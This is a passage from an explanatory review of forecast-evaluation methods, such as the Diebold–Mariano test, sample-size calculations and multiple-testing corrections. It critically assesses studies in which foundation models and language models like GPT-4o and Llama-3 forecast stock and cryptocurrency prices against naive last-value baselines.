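For the first two measures and Theil's U, lower is better, and 1 means the model tied with that measure's baseline. A positive R-squared means the model beat the last-value forecast. The model wins on relative MAE because it was closer on three days out of four, but loses on the squared measures because of its one large error.

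A model can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast, because the denominator comes from the training period, when the stock was calmer. The last-value forecast has a MASE of 1.40 here. MASE also rises with the horizon. On a random walk, the last-value forecast would have a MASE of about 4.6 at 21 days ahead.

Theil's U and this R-squared contain the same information, because R-squared equals 1 − U². Both have several versions, and many finance papers use the historical mean return as the benchmark instead of the last value. Realistic R-squared values are small. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin say that researchers usually report an R-squared below 1% for daily stock returns, which corresponds to a U of 0.995 or higher.

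### The Diebold–Mariano test

Gains of half a per cent can easily be luck. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe as essentially a robust t-statistic.

1. Choose a loss, such as the absolute error, and calculate it for both forecasts on every date.
2. Subtract the model's loss from the baseline's on each date. A positive difference favours the model.
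3. Average the differences.
4. Estimate the uncertainty of that average. For forecasts h days ahead, take the variance of the differences, add twice their autocovariances at lags 1 to h − 1, divide by the number of dates and take the square root.
5. Divide the average by this standard error. If the result is beyond ±1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a model has a MAPE of 1.98% over 250 daily forecasts, against 2.00% for repeating the last value, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The standard error is 0.3/√250, or 0.019, and the test statistic is about 1.05, so the model's lead could easily be due to chance. If the lead stayed the same size, it would become significant after about 860 days.

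Step 4 matters because longer forecasts overlap. If a researcher makes a 20-day forecast every day for 250 days, consecutive forecasts share 19 of their 20 days, and the 250 forecasts cover only about twelve separate 20-day periods. Ignoring the overlap can make the standard error too small by a factor of up to about √20, or 4.5, which would turn an insignificant test statistic of 1 into a 4.5 that looks significant.

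The autocovariances are hard to estimate from few dates. A common correction, from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, shrinks the statistic and compares it with a t-distribution. For 200 forecasts at a 20-day horizon, it multiplies the statistic by 0.90. If the estimated variance is negative, there is no valid statistic to correct. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, showed that this often happens when samples are small and horizons long.

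Assets that move together also make a sample look larger than it is. If the loss differences of N assets have an average correlation of ρ, the assets provide about as much information per date as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent assets. That is about two independent assets for 21 coins with a correlation of 0.5, and about five for 1,584 tokens with a correlation of 0.2. A researcher can account for this by averaging the losses across all assets on each date and then testing the series of daily averages.

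*The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026) reports that foundation models beat traditional baselines on crop and other commodity prices. The only comparison without a significant win was Chronos, Amazon's foundation model, against the naive forecast. This is some of the better evidence for foundation models, but the tests pool errors across all commodities and horizons, so the wins are probably less certain than their p-values suggest.

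In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold writes that the Diebold-Mariano test was intended for comparing forecasts, not models. A significant result shows that one set of forecasts was better over the dates in the sample. Claiming that the model behind them will keep forecasting better needs more support, especially if the sample covers a single kind of market.

### How many forecasts are enough

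Directional accuracy needs surprisingly large samples. To distinguish a true accuracy p from 50% with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, a researcher needs about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

independent forecasts.

| True accuracy | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 2,180 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

Confirming an accuracy of 52%, roughly what a day-to-day correlation of 0.06 would give, takes about 19 years of trading days. A language model with a knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026 had only about 110 US trading days of clean data by early December. A test on one stock over those days would reliably detect only an accuracy of about 63% or more. Testing many stocks helps, but less than one might expect from their number.

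The sample size for the market is the number of dates, and repeated runs do not increase it. If a researcher asks a model for the same 100 forecasts 20 times and the runs always agree, the 2,000 answers contain no more evidence than the first 100. If the model answers at random each time, the errors average out, but the result is only a more precise estimate of how well random guessing performs. Real models fall in between. Upadhyay drew 20 price paths per forecast from Kronos, a foundation model trained on financial data, and on average about 18 of the 20 pointed the same way. Repeated runs are still useful because they show how much a score varies with random sampling.

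### The best of many

If twenty models with no skill each make 100 independent up-or-down forecasts, their average accuracy will be about 50%, but the best of them will typically score about 59%. Trying four prompts on five models creates the same problem, as does trying different lengths of price history or different coins. A p-value calculated for the best result alone is then far too small.

The simplest remedy for multiple testing, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin list ten tests against the random walk. Two are significant at the 5% level, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Google, both with p = 0.0421. The corrected threshold is 0.005, so neither remains significant. The paper does not adjust the p-values and describes the two results as exploratory.

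The Google result also looks too good. Moirai's MAE was 23% below that of a zero forecast. With roughly normal errors, that would mean explaining about 40% of the variance of daily returns, while the same paper cites a usual ceiling of 1%. The test had ten windows of 20 days, and a calculation error seems at least as likely as real predictive skill.

Hansen's test of superior predictive ability handles the selection problem more directly. It resamples the test dates many times to estimate how good the best candidate would look if none had any skill. The Model Confidence Set, which Brini used for volatility, returns the models that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

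The most convincing check is to test on new data. During development, Upadhyay found that Kronos's daily forecasts for Nasdaq futures had a rank correlation of +0.133 with the next day's return. On new data from January 2025 to May 2026 the correlation was +0.116 (p = 0.015), which many papers would report as a success. But trading one small contract on the forecasts earned $4,682, while always holding the contract earned $13,587. On a further 119 days the correlation was −0.008. The same forecast did well on S&P 500 futures over a similar period (p = 0.004), but Upadhyay did not claim this as a finding because the main test had already failed and this was one of four results he then examined.

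### Foundation models against naive forecasts

Recent comparisons of foundation models with naive forecasts have many of these weaknesses, and most still do not show that the foundation models are clearly better.

*Time Series Forecasting based on Solana Digital Asset Dataset* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the market value of 1,584 tokens on the Solana blockchain up to three days ahead. The last column gives the number of tokens on which each model had a lower MAPE than the seasonal naive forecast.

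| Model | Median MAPE | Tokens on which it beat seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 15.2% | |
| PatchTST, a neural network trained on each token | 14.3% | 772 (49%) |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | 18.1% | 683 (43%) |
| Chronos, zero-shot | 19.4% | 681 (43%) |
| TimeGPT, from the company Nixtla | 55.5% | 244 (15%) |

No model beat the naive forecast on even half the tokens. The test covers only 14 to 16 March 2025, so one market-wide move could have decided the ranking, but the significance tests treat the tokens as independent. Prophet, which fits a trend and seasonal curves, had a median MAPE of 0.4%. This is hardly believable, since every other method missed by 14% or more on the same tokens. The most likely explanation is that Prophet's training data included the test days. The naive forecast is also unclear, because the paper describes a season of 1,440 minutes although the data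 are daily.

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *TimeGPT's Potential in Cryptocurrency Forecasting* (Wang, Braslavski and Ignatov, 2025), reported more favourable results. It forecast 21 major coins seven steps ahead. TimeGPT had the lowest average MAPE of the nine models, 2.73% on daily data and 0.69% on hourly data, and Diebold–Mariano tests supported its lead. However, TimeGPT was fine-tuned, and the only naive baseline was seasonal.

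Without a last-value baseline, it is hard to tell whether TimeGPT's MAPE of 2.73% is good. Averaged over a seven-day horizon, the last-value forecast has a MAPE of about 1.5 times the daily volatility, so it would also score 2.73% if the coins' volatility was 1.8% a day. It would match the hourly result at a volatility of about 2.2% a day. Both volatilities are low for a group that includes Dogecoin and Shiba Inu, but possible. TimeGPT may have been skilful, or the test period may have been unusually calm.

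The trading results leave the same doubt. The study measured each strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility. Zero-shot Chronos was best on bitcoin, with a ratio of 1.03 between June 2024 and June 2025. Bitcoin rose by roughly 70% over that year, so holding it would probably have done about as well. TimeGPT with extra inputs had a much higher ratio of 4.29 on Ethereum, but only an average one on bitcoin.

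Kourntidis did include the last value as a baseline, and published enough detail to show the effect of choosing the best result. He forecast Microsoft's share price through 2023 and varied the amount of past data from one to ten years. The ranges below are the lowest and highest MAPE over the ten lengths.

| Horizon | Last value | ARIMA | TimesFM | Chronos | Sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.23% | 1.21–1.23% | 1.26–1.39% | 1.31–1.46% | 1.28–1.37% |
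| 5 days | 1.97% | 1.94–1.98% | 1.98–2.13% | 2.10–2.36% | 2.03–2.21% |
| 21 days | 3.06% | 3.03–3.17% | 2.87–3.24% | 3.27–3.39% | 3.43–4.27% |
| 63 days | 7.17% | 6.69–7.27% | 6.64–7.40% | 5.67–7.71% | 7.44–9.71% |

At one and five days, none of the three foundation models beat the last value with any length of data. The thesis's abstract highlights TimesFM's 2.87% at 21 days, but that result came from six years of data, which nobody could have known in advance to choose. The other nine lengths all did worse than the last value.

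The case for Chronos is stronger at 63 days, where it beat the last value at seven of the ten lengths, with an average MAPE of 6.93%. But a year holds only four separate 63-day periods. Microsoft's shares also rose by more than half in 2023, so any forecast with some upward drift had an advantage. Without a drift baseline, the thesis can't separate this advantage from forecasting skill. The foundation models may also have seen 2023 prices in training.

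Upadhyay's study avoids most of these problems. He fixed the analysis plan before opening the test data, required a gain of at least 0.5% over a no-change forecast, and resampled whole days to account for dependence between forecasts. He then tested five foundation models on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, using four kinds of input and horizons from 5 to 120 minutes. None of the 160 combinations beat the no-change forecast, and the superior predictive ability test gave p = 1.000 in both markets. With ordinary price inputs, the models' errors were 2% to 15% larger than those of the no-change forecast.

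He also planted a pattern in artificial data to check what the test could detect. When each one-minute return had a 70% chance of repeating the previous sign, a simple linear regression trained on this data detected the pattern at the five-minute horizon in 9 of 11 trials. Chronos-2 and TiRex, two of the foundation models, detected it in none. With an 80% chance, they recovered part of the pattern, and their error fell by a third to a half as much as that of a forecaster who knew the rule. When the chance was below about 60%, even that forecaster rarely passed the test, so a pattern that weak could exist in real prices without being detected. Beating a foundation model on short-run returns is therefore a low bar for a language model, which still has to beat the last-value forecast.

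## Experiments that give the model only past prices

The simplest zero-shot test puts a list of past prices into a prompt and asks a general-purpose language model for the next one. The prompt contains no news, earnings or interest rates, so any skill has to come from patterns in the prices. Decades of research have found few such patterns for single stocks over short horizons.

### From a price list to a forecast

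The studies differ in detail but follow roughly the same procedure.

1. Choose a window of past data. *PRICE* uses 96 hourly bitcoin prices, or four days. Other tests use anything from 30 daily returns to three years of daily closing prices.
2. Round or rescale the numbers. A price of 54504.06 might become 54504, or 0.84 after subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation.
3. Write the numbers as text, usually with commas between them.
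4. Add an instruction, such as "return only the next number". Some methods skip this and let the model continue the list.
5. Run the model once, or draw many answers and take the median.
6. Have a program read the forecast from the answer and discard any answer it can't read.
7. For longer horizons, ask for all the future prices at once, or ask for one price, append it to the list and ask again.

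Much of this procedure comes from LLMTime, which Gruver and colleagues published in 2023. An LLMTime prompt for GPT-3 contains only numbers, with a space between digits so that each digit becomes one token. It omits decimal points because every number has the same precision. The example stock's prices of 100, 102, 101, 104 and 103 would become "1 0 0 , 1 0 2 , 1 0 1 , 1 0 4 , 1 0 3". LLaMA-2 already uses one token per digit, and the extra spaces made its forecasts worse.

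LLMTime also rescales the series so that a high percentile equals 1. If it scaled by the maximum instead, the prompt would never contain a number above 1, and the model might not produce one. An optional offset shifts the series before scaling. The program reverses both steps to turn the model's output back into prices.

An earlier method, PromptCast, phrased forecasting as a question in plain English. With the same models, LLMTime did better than PromptCast on mean absolute error and on the continuous ranked probability score, which rates a whole forecast distribution and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. The comparison used eight series on subjects such as air passengers, milk production and wine sales. These series have trends and seasonal patterns that a model can continue, while share prices mostly lack them.

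Gruver and colleagues also found that chat models forecast worse than base models. GPT-4 had larger errors than GPT-3, and the chat versions of LLaMA-2 were generally worse than the base versions. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4's tokeniser and to training models for conversation, which can make them overconfident. Most later price studies use chat models.

### Linear models and added noise

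Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) argued in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* that LLMTime had originally been compared with outdated neural networks. They added newer networks and two linear models, fitting the linear models only to the data in the language model's prompt. The newer networks and the linear models were both more accurate than the language models on a standard set of five datasets. Fitting and running a linear model also took less time than getting a forecast from LLaMA-2 7B.

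One of the datasets contains exchange rates, which behave much like share prices. The linear models had mean absolute errors of 0.23 and 0.26 in the benchmark's normalised units, against 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for Llama 3.1 70B. Smoothing the input first reduced Llama's error to 0.38 at best and did not help GPT-4o on this measure. These results come from only the last test window, where the language models did worse than linear models that need very little compute. The comparison does not include the last-value forecast, so it does not show whether the linear models had any skill.

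Park and colleagues traced the problem to noise. GPT-4 continued exact mathematical functions almost perfectly, but its error rose sharply when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to values between 0 and 1. On a collection of real series, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 70B had slightly lower absolute error than one linear model before noise was added. Adding noise raised the error of LLaMA-3 8B from 0.72 to 1.03, while the linear model's error stayed at 0.71. Language models can therefore be decent forecasters of clean series, but short-run price changes are nearly all noise.

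Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection*, took the opposite approach and added noise. Their method, NLTS, makes several noisy copies of the series, gets a forecast from each and takes the median. The noise that worked best was usually 0.5% to 2% of the series' standard deviation. This does not necessarily contradict Park and colleagues, who measured the effect of noise on a single series. NLTS combines forecasts from several noisy copies, so quirks in how the model reads particular digits can cancel out.

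Two of the test series are market data from after the models were trained, so the models could not have recalled the outcomes. The table lists mean absolute errors on a rescaled series.

| Series | NLTS | LLMTime | ARIMA | iTransformer, a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones index, hourly, May to July 2025 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.156 |
| SZ300 index, by the minute, 6 to 9 May 2025 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.022 |

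NLTS has about half the error of ARIMA on both. A sensible ARIMA model of a price series stays close to the last price. If the ARIMA forecasts had done so here, NLTS would have predicted roughly three quarters of the variance of index moves, which is implausible. The ARIMA forecasts probably drifted away from the last price, or the test periods happened to suit the language model. Including a last-value forecast as a baseline would have settled the question.

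The size of the gain is also uncertain because Yin and colleagues report each dataset's result at whichever noise level worked best, and a forecaster could not have known that level in advance. On one dataset of electricity transformer readings, GPT-4's forecasts improved by 23% with the smallest amount of noise, got 2% worse with the next smallest, and improved by 11%, 29% and 3% as more noise was added. That pattern looks more like luck than a "sweet spot". Their theoretical argument adds little support because its key inequality compares the average signed difference between forecast and target with and without noise, so a forecast that is far too low would satisfy it.

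### Bitcoin by the hour

*PRICE*, by Maryam Fakhari and Mehran Safayani, contains the most detailed price-only test of a cryptocurrency among these studies. It uses a compressed version of Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to forecast prices over the next eight hours. The zero-shot tests cover August to early October 2024. Meta released Llama-3 8B that April, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes.

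Rounding prices to whole dollars cut the zero-shot MAPE from 4.23% to 3.01%, a surprisingly large improvement given that the cents carry almost no information. It also cut sMAPE from 5.42% to 3.05% and RMSE from 12% to 5% of the average price. If about 1.2% of the forecasts with decimals were close to zero, for instance because some digits went missing, that would account for all three differences. Rounding probably prevented a few such errors and left the typical forecast unchanged.

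Standardising the prices gave a much higher MAPE, 9.43%, but this figure, like those in the paper's final comparison, appears to be calculated from the standardised numbers, not from dollars. The paper reports the squared error in both standardised units and dollars, which implies that one standardised unit is about $16,600. Because standardising also subtracts the mean, a $60,000 price becomes a little under 1.2 units. An error of $1,800 is 3% of that price but about 9% of its standardised value, so the standardised format was probably about as accurate as rounding. The number format can break the model's answers, but there is little sign here that it improves the forecast.

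The model can forecast all eight prices in one answer (direct forecasting) or one price at a time (recursive forecasting). These methods differ less for language models than for ordinary statistical models, because a language model writing a list of eight prices also generates each number with the earlier ones as input. The recursive version starts a new prompt for every hour, drops the oldest price and needs only one number per answer. This makes the answers easier to read, and all 1,441 were valid, compared with 1,182 with the direct method. But an extreme forecast for the first hour becomes part of the input for the second, and the prompt does not distinguish it from a real price.

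In the paper's rounding experiment, however, all 1,441 answers to the same direct prompt were reported as valid. The gap is far too large to come from random sampling, and the paper does not explain it.

None of the paper's comparisons includes the last-value forecast, so the table below uses an estimate of its error. The earlier estimate of 0.8% of the price, which assumed hourly volatility of about 0.5%, is about $490 at a price of $60,000. If hourly volatility was 0.6%, the error would be about 1.0%, or $590. Bitcoin's occasional very large moves would lower both figures somewhat.

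| Forecast of the next eight hours | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, reasoning before it answers | $13,559 |
| Llama-3 8B, two solved examples in the prompt | $3,296 |
| Llama-3 8B, all eight prices at once | $2,064 |
| Llama-3 8B, one price at a time | $1,780 |
| GPT-nano, reasoning before it answers | $958 |
| GPT-mini, reasoning before it answers | $538 |
| GPT-mini, one price at a time | $519 |
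| Last value (estimate) | $490 to $590 |
| Llama-3 8B after fine-tuning, same prompt | $433 |

Zero-shot Llama had at least three times the error of repeating the latest price. GPT-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, roughly matched that baseline. Larger models are not necessarily more accurate, as DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error of about $1,700 after conversion from standardised units.

The two solved examples probably hurt accuracy because one of them showed bitcoin at around $27,000, less than half its price during the test. The paper makes a similar point about anchoring. Llama's reasoning prompt hurt accuracy far more. Its answers missed by an average of $13,559 on a $60,000 asset, so many of them must have been implausible as price forecasts, yet 1,403 passed the validity check.

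The fine-tuned model's $433 error is below the estimated last-value error, but this likely reflects how the prices were calculated rather than foresight. The "closing prices" look like averages of the 60 one-minute prices in each hour. Binance, the exchange that supplied the data, quotes bitcoin to the cent, while the paper's example input is 69340.060666667, which gives a whole number of cents when multiplied by 60. Even if prices are a random walk, successive changes in hourly averages have a correlation of about 0.25, because a rise late in one hour lifts the average of the next. A model can therefore beat a forecast that repeats the last hourly average by learning to extend the last move. A trader couldn't profit from this, because the market price has already moved by the time the hour's average is known.

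### Answers that disappear

All error figures in *PRICE* cover valid answers only. This common practice can make a model look better than it is if invalid answers are not random. Failures may cluster on difficult days, when prices jump or gain an extra digit.

Dropping a language model's unreadable answers can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a test has 80 calm days, on which both the model and the last-value forecast miss by 1%, and 20 turbulent days, on which both miss by 5%. Each has an average error of 1.8%. If the model gives unreadable answers on half the turbulent days and the researcher leaves those days out of its average, its error falls to 1.44%, about a fifth lower than that of the last-value forecast.

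The benchmark in *When LLM Meets Time Series* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the same scoring problem, although its forecasting tasks are about electricity and the models write and run code instead of continuing a list of numbers. In one set of tasks, the models had to forecast electricity load from weather data while keeping the load's variability within a stated limit.

| Model | Success rate | MAPE on successes |
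|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 35% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 6% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R | 94% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 20% |

Gemini 2.0's MAPE is less than half of DeepSeek-R's, but it almost certainly comes from a single forecast. Gemini's success rate is 5%, and every success rate for these tasks is a multiple of one seventeenth. Its reported standard deviation of zero also fits a single forecast. Forecasts with errors above 100% count as failures, so the MAPE excludes the worst forecasts as well as the unreadable ones. Ye and colleagues report the success rates next to the errors, so readers can spot the problem.

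The fairest comparison scores the model and the baseline on the same dates and also reports the valid-output rate. Replacing each failed answer with the last price can improve a bad model's score when it fails, even though the method sounds stricter and is what a sensible user would do. If the 259 missing direct forecasts in *PRICE* were replaced with the last price, at an estimated error of $590, Llama's average error would drop from $2,064 to about $1,800.

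### Twelve coins for a day, 150 stocks for a quarter

Some studies cover more assets but very few dates. *Large Language Models for Nowcasting Cryptocurrency Market Conditions* (Dutta, Lakshmi and colleagues, 2025) gave five models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, DeepSeek's reasoning model and Grok 4) one day of minute-by-minute prices for 12 crypto-assets. Nowcasting means estimating the present or very recent past, so the horizons are extremely short. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate on most assets. All five models did well on stablecoins and poorly on the most erratic coins.

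The last-value forecast would produce the same ordering of assets. A coin with 2.5% daily volatility has a volatility of about 0.07% per minute, so repeating its last price gives an error of about 0.05% a minute ahead. Dutta and colleagues describe the stablecoin results as evidence of "nowcast strength" in calm conditions, but always predicting one dollar would also do well. Gemini's lead is more interesting, though one day is very little data, especially for coins that tend to move together.

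The researchers also ran each forecast twice and report that the second pass lowered errors by 1.2% on average. If they scored only the better of the two answers, the error could not have risen, because they would have used the actual outcome to choose. If the two answers had independent errors of the same typical size, keeping the better one would cut the average error by about 40%. An improvement of 1.2% suggests the two answers were nearly the same or both missed the same market move.

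*Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Stock Market Decision-Making* (2026) tested GPT-4.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on investment decisions instead of price predictions. It covered 150 stocks, 50 each from India, the United States and South Africa. Each model received the stock's name and about three years of daily closing prices. It then had to say whether to buy the stock, whether to sell or hold it, or which of two stocks to choose, for horizons of one and three months. GPT-4.0 was right 56% of the time, Llama 48% and Gemini 39%.

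Those figures mean little without the base rates. "Buy" was correct only if the stock gained at least 2.5%. For a stock with 9% monthly volatility and no drift, that happens about 39% of the time, so always answering "Not to Buy" would be right in 61% of one-month cases. The same goes for always answering "Hold". The questions about pairs have more possible answers and a lower base rate, so one overall accuracy mixes tasks of quite different difficulty.

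Some selling comparisons were impossible to answer correctly. When both stocks fell by 2.5% or more, the correct label was "Both", but the models could answer only "Stock A", "Stock B" or "None". The selling prompt also has the models choose between selling at the end of the horizon and holding beyond it, but the score depends on the return up to that point.

The price data run from March 2022 to 28 March 2025, and the researchers held back the final month or the final three months. All the one-month answers concern March 2025, when the S&P 500 fell by about 6%, and the three-month answers concern the quarter that includes it. A cautious model would have appeared to perform well on US stocks that month even if it could not interpret a price history. The researchers rightly state that the study is not a benchmark against trained forecasting systems.

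Its finding that accuracy was highest for volatile stocks, at 51%, is also doubtful. The study puts some US stocks in a "low" volatility group, with annual volatility below 5%, but almost no stock is that stable. It may have mixed volatilities expressed as fractions with others expressed as percentages.

### What models do with recent returns

The studies so far mostly test whether the forecasts are accurate. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model arrives at its forecasts. This is probably more useful, since it identifies errors that should also appear in other tests.

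The researchers first had GPT-4o rank the stocks in 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people competed to rank ten stocks by their return over the next week. They gave it only each stock's previous 12 weekly returns, without the company's name. The correlation between its rankings and the average human rankings was 0.28.

GPT-4o gave higher ranks to stocks that had recently risen, and returns from the last three weeks were estimated to affect its rankings most. But recent winners tended to do slightly worse the following week, so GPT-4o's rankings were negatively related to the next week's returns. People made a similar mistake, but they reacted more strongly to recent losses, while GPT-4o reacted more strongly to recent gains.

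This tendency to extend recent moves, called extrapolation, was hard to remove. GPT-4o extrapolated from both price charts and numbers, and it still did so when the researchers labelled the same numbers as changes in cash flow. It even extrapolated from artificial series in which rises tended to follow falls. Telling it to reason step by step or to avoid behavioural biases did not solve the problem. The best prompt, which asked it to reflect on a well-known paper about investors' extrapolation and then rewrite its own instructions, reduced the effect by about 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed similar patterns when forecasting the whole US market, and their forecasts had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 with GPT-4o's.

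A model with this tendency behaves like a momentum baseline. It should do well in a test period with a strong trend and badly when the trend reverses, so a good score over a few weeks of a rising market is weak evidence that the model can forecast prices.

GPT-4o's forecasts were also too high. Chen and colleagues took 500 random stock-months between 1926 and 2023, gave the model the preceding ten years of monthly returns and asked for the next month's. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the returns in the prompts and 1.12% for the actual outcomes, partly because it rarely forecast a negative return. Compounded over a year, the average forecast is about 27% and the average outcome about 14%. Single stocks often move by 10% in a month, so a bias of 0.9 percentage points barely changes the average error, and a study that reports only MAPE would miss it.

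The format of the past data also affects forecasts. Charts of past prices led to more pessimistic forecasts than charts of the same stocks' returns, the opposite of what an earlier experiment found in people. Asking for a future price instead of a future return made little difference. Two price-only studies could therefore reach different conclusions about a model's optimism just because one supplied prices and the other returns.

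### Ranges and the risk of large losses

The basic check on a model's forecast ranges is interval coverage, the share of actual outcomes that fall inside them. If a model gives 80% intervals, about 80 of every 100 outcomes should fall inside them. The intervals should also be narrow, since a range from −100% to +1,000% would cover practically everything.

In the test with 500 stock-months, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the 10th and 90th percentiles of the next month's return. The range between them should have covered 80% of outcomes but covered 69%. With 500 cases, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the shortfall is too large to be chance. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the ten years of returns in the prompt covered 78%. Actual returns were above GPT-4o's range 19% of the time and below it 11% of the time, which suggests that it underestimated how often individual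 stocks have very large gains.

A researcher can also build a range by sampling many forecasts. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Pele, Bolovăneanu and colleagues, 2025) does this to estimate two standard measures of financial risk, Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall. Value at Risk is the loss that an investment should exceed only with a stated small probability. If a $10,000 portfolio has a one-day 1% Value at Risk of $300, it should lose more than $300 on about one day in a hundred. Expected Shortfall is the average loss on those bad days, which might be $450 for this portfolio. Unlike Value at Risk, it reflects how large the losses are on the worst days.

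One study gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the last 30 to 150 daily log returns in LLMTime's format and drew 1,024 forecasts for the next day. The first percentile of those draws is the 1% Value at Risk, and the average of the draws below it is the Expected Shortfall. If the 1% Value at Risk is accurate, losses exceed it on 1% of days. The data cover nine indices for shares, bonds, commodities and cryptocurrencies from October 2021 to March 2024. The study compared the language models with versions of GARCH and EWMA. EWMA forecasts variance from past squared returns, with more weight on recent days.

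| Model | Failure rate, S&P 500 | Failure rate, crypto index | Range over nine indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 30 days | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.5–1.5% |
| GPT-3.5, 150 days | 0% | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| GPT-4, 30 days | 8.4% | 9.2% | 6.8–10.4% |
| GPT-4o, 30 days | 5.4% | 6.9% | 5.4–8.5% |
| GARCH, adaptive window | 0.9% | 1.5% | 0.6–2.1% |
| EWMA, 80 days | 1.1% | 2.6% | 1.1–2.6% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o badly underestimated risk. On the S&P 500, GPT-4 failed on 48 of about 574 days and GPT-4o on 31, when fewer than six failures were expected for each. GPT-3.5's results look excellent with a 30-day window, and Pele and colleagues conclude that it can compete with the econometric models at short windows.

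Their other results make that hard to accept. The median of GPT-3.5's forecasts should be close to the typical daily return, which is about zero, but its average error with a 30-day window was 4.4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In a separate test on the crypto index, the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. All the draws should then be nearly identical, so the Value at Risk is just the model's single most likely forecast. Actual losses exceeded GPT-3.5's Value at Risk on only 0.71% of days, which means its most likely forecast was a loss worse than what happened on more than 99% of days. Pele and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the left tail of returns, but it is more like forecasting a crash every day.

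The rescaling step may be responsible. LLMTime's published code sets the offset, the return that is rescaled to zero, below the lowest return in the window by a fixed fraction of the window's range, here 35%. If GPT-3.5 often produced numbers close to zero, the program would convert them into losses larger than any in the window. With normally distributed returns and a 30-day window, the offset is about 3.5 standard deviations below the average. For indices with daily volatility of about 1.2%, this would mean a typical error of 4.2 percentage points, close to the observed 4.4. A longer window usually contains a worse minimum, which would also explain why GPT-3.5's errors grew and its failures vanished as the window lengthened. If this guess is right, GPT-3.5's Value at Risk came mostly from a formula based on the worst recent day.

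The forecasts sampled from GPT-4 and GPT-4o were too close together, consistent with the overconfidence that Gruver and colleagues saw in chat models. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut GPT-4's failure rate on the crypto index from 16.4% to 4.6%, which is still several times too high. The width of a sampled range therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, so a study that reports a model's uncertainty without the temperature omits essential information. GARCH has no such setting, costs nothing to run and took well under a second in most versions, while a GPT-4 forecast took more than 20 seconds and cost about seven cents.

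## Benchmarks that add news, filings and search tools

Language models learn mainly from text, so they might forecast better from news than from lists of prices. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) popularized this idea by comparing ChatGPT's responses to company headlines with the stocks' next-day returns. Later benchmarks added company filings, economic data and search tools, and some required models to predict an actual price.

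### Headlines and the next day's return

According to the 2023 abstract of *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, ChatGPT labelled each headline good, bad or irrelevant for the company's share price, and the researchers turned the labels into a numerical score. They simulated buying stocks with positive scores and selling those with negative scores. In the April 2024 version, Lopez-Lira and Tang report that this strategy earned more than 400% before trading costs between October 2021 and December 2022. The Sharpe ratio was 3.8 with GPT-4 and 3.1 with GPT-3.5. Older and much smaller models such as GPT-2 and BERT did not significantly predict returns.

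Fortune (2023) reported the researchers' claim that ChatGPT could beat the market. Trading costs make that doubtful. The gain was 350% if each trade cost 0.10% and 50% if it cost 0.25%. Because proportional costs compound with each trade, these figures imply a gain of more than 800% before costs, about twice the headline figure of "over 400%". Either the headline figure is a very loose lower bound or the figures come from different calculations. In both cases, a cost of 0.25% per trade removes most of the profit.

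The signal was also strongest where trading is hardest. Its estimated effect on returns was more than four times as large for very small companies as for the rest, and it was stronger after bad news, which a trader can profit from only by selling borrowed shares. Lopez-Lira and Tang explain this with a model in which some investors absorb only part of the news at first, so the price moves part of the way immediately and the rest later. The cost and risk of trading stop faster investors from correcting the price sooner.

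In the latest version, from October 2025, Lopez-Lira and Tang report that GPT-4 had a hit rate of about 90% on the initial price reaction, which nobody could have traded on, and that its scores also predicted the later drift. The 90% is measured on daily portfolios, not single stocks. If a model is right about 55% of individual stocks, a portfolio of 100 stocks moves in the predicted direction about 90% of the time, as long as the stocks' other movements are independent. The strategy's returns fell as more people used language models, which is consistent with prices now absorbing headlines faster.

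This is reasonable evidence that a language model can tell good news from bad, and that small companies' share prices were slow to reflect the news in 2021 and 2022. It provides little evidence about price forecasts, because labeling news "good" does not predict how far the price will move.

### The last price against models that read the news

*LEAF* tests price forecasts directly. A search agent collects dated events about 30 large companies, such as Apple and Walmart. Two other agents check the dates and facts, which removes most but not all information from after the forecast date. Each model receives 14 days of prices, with or without the events, and forecasts the price three or seven days ahead. The table shows the MAPE for the models whose price results Tan and colleagues report.

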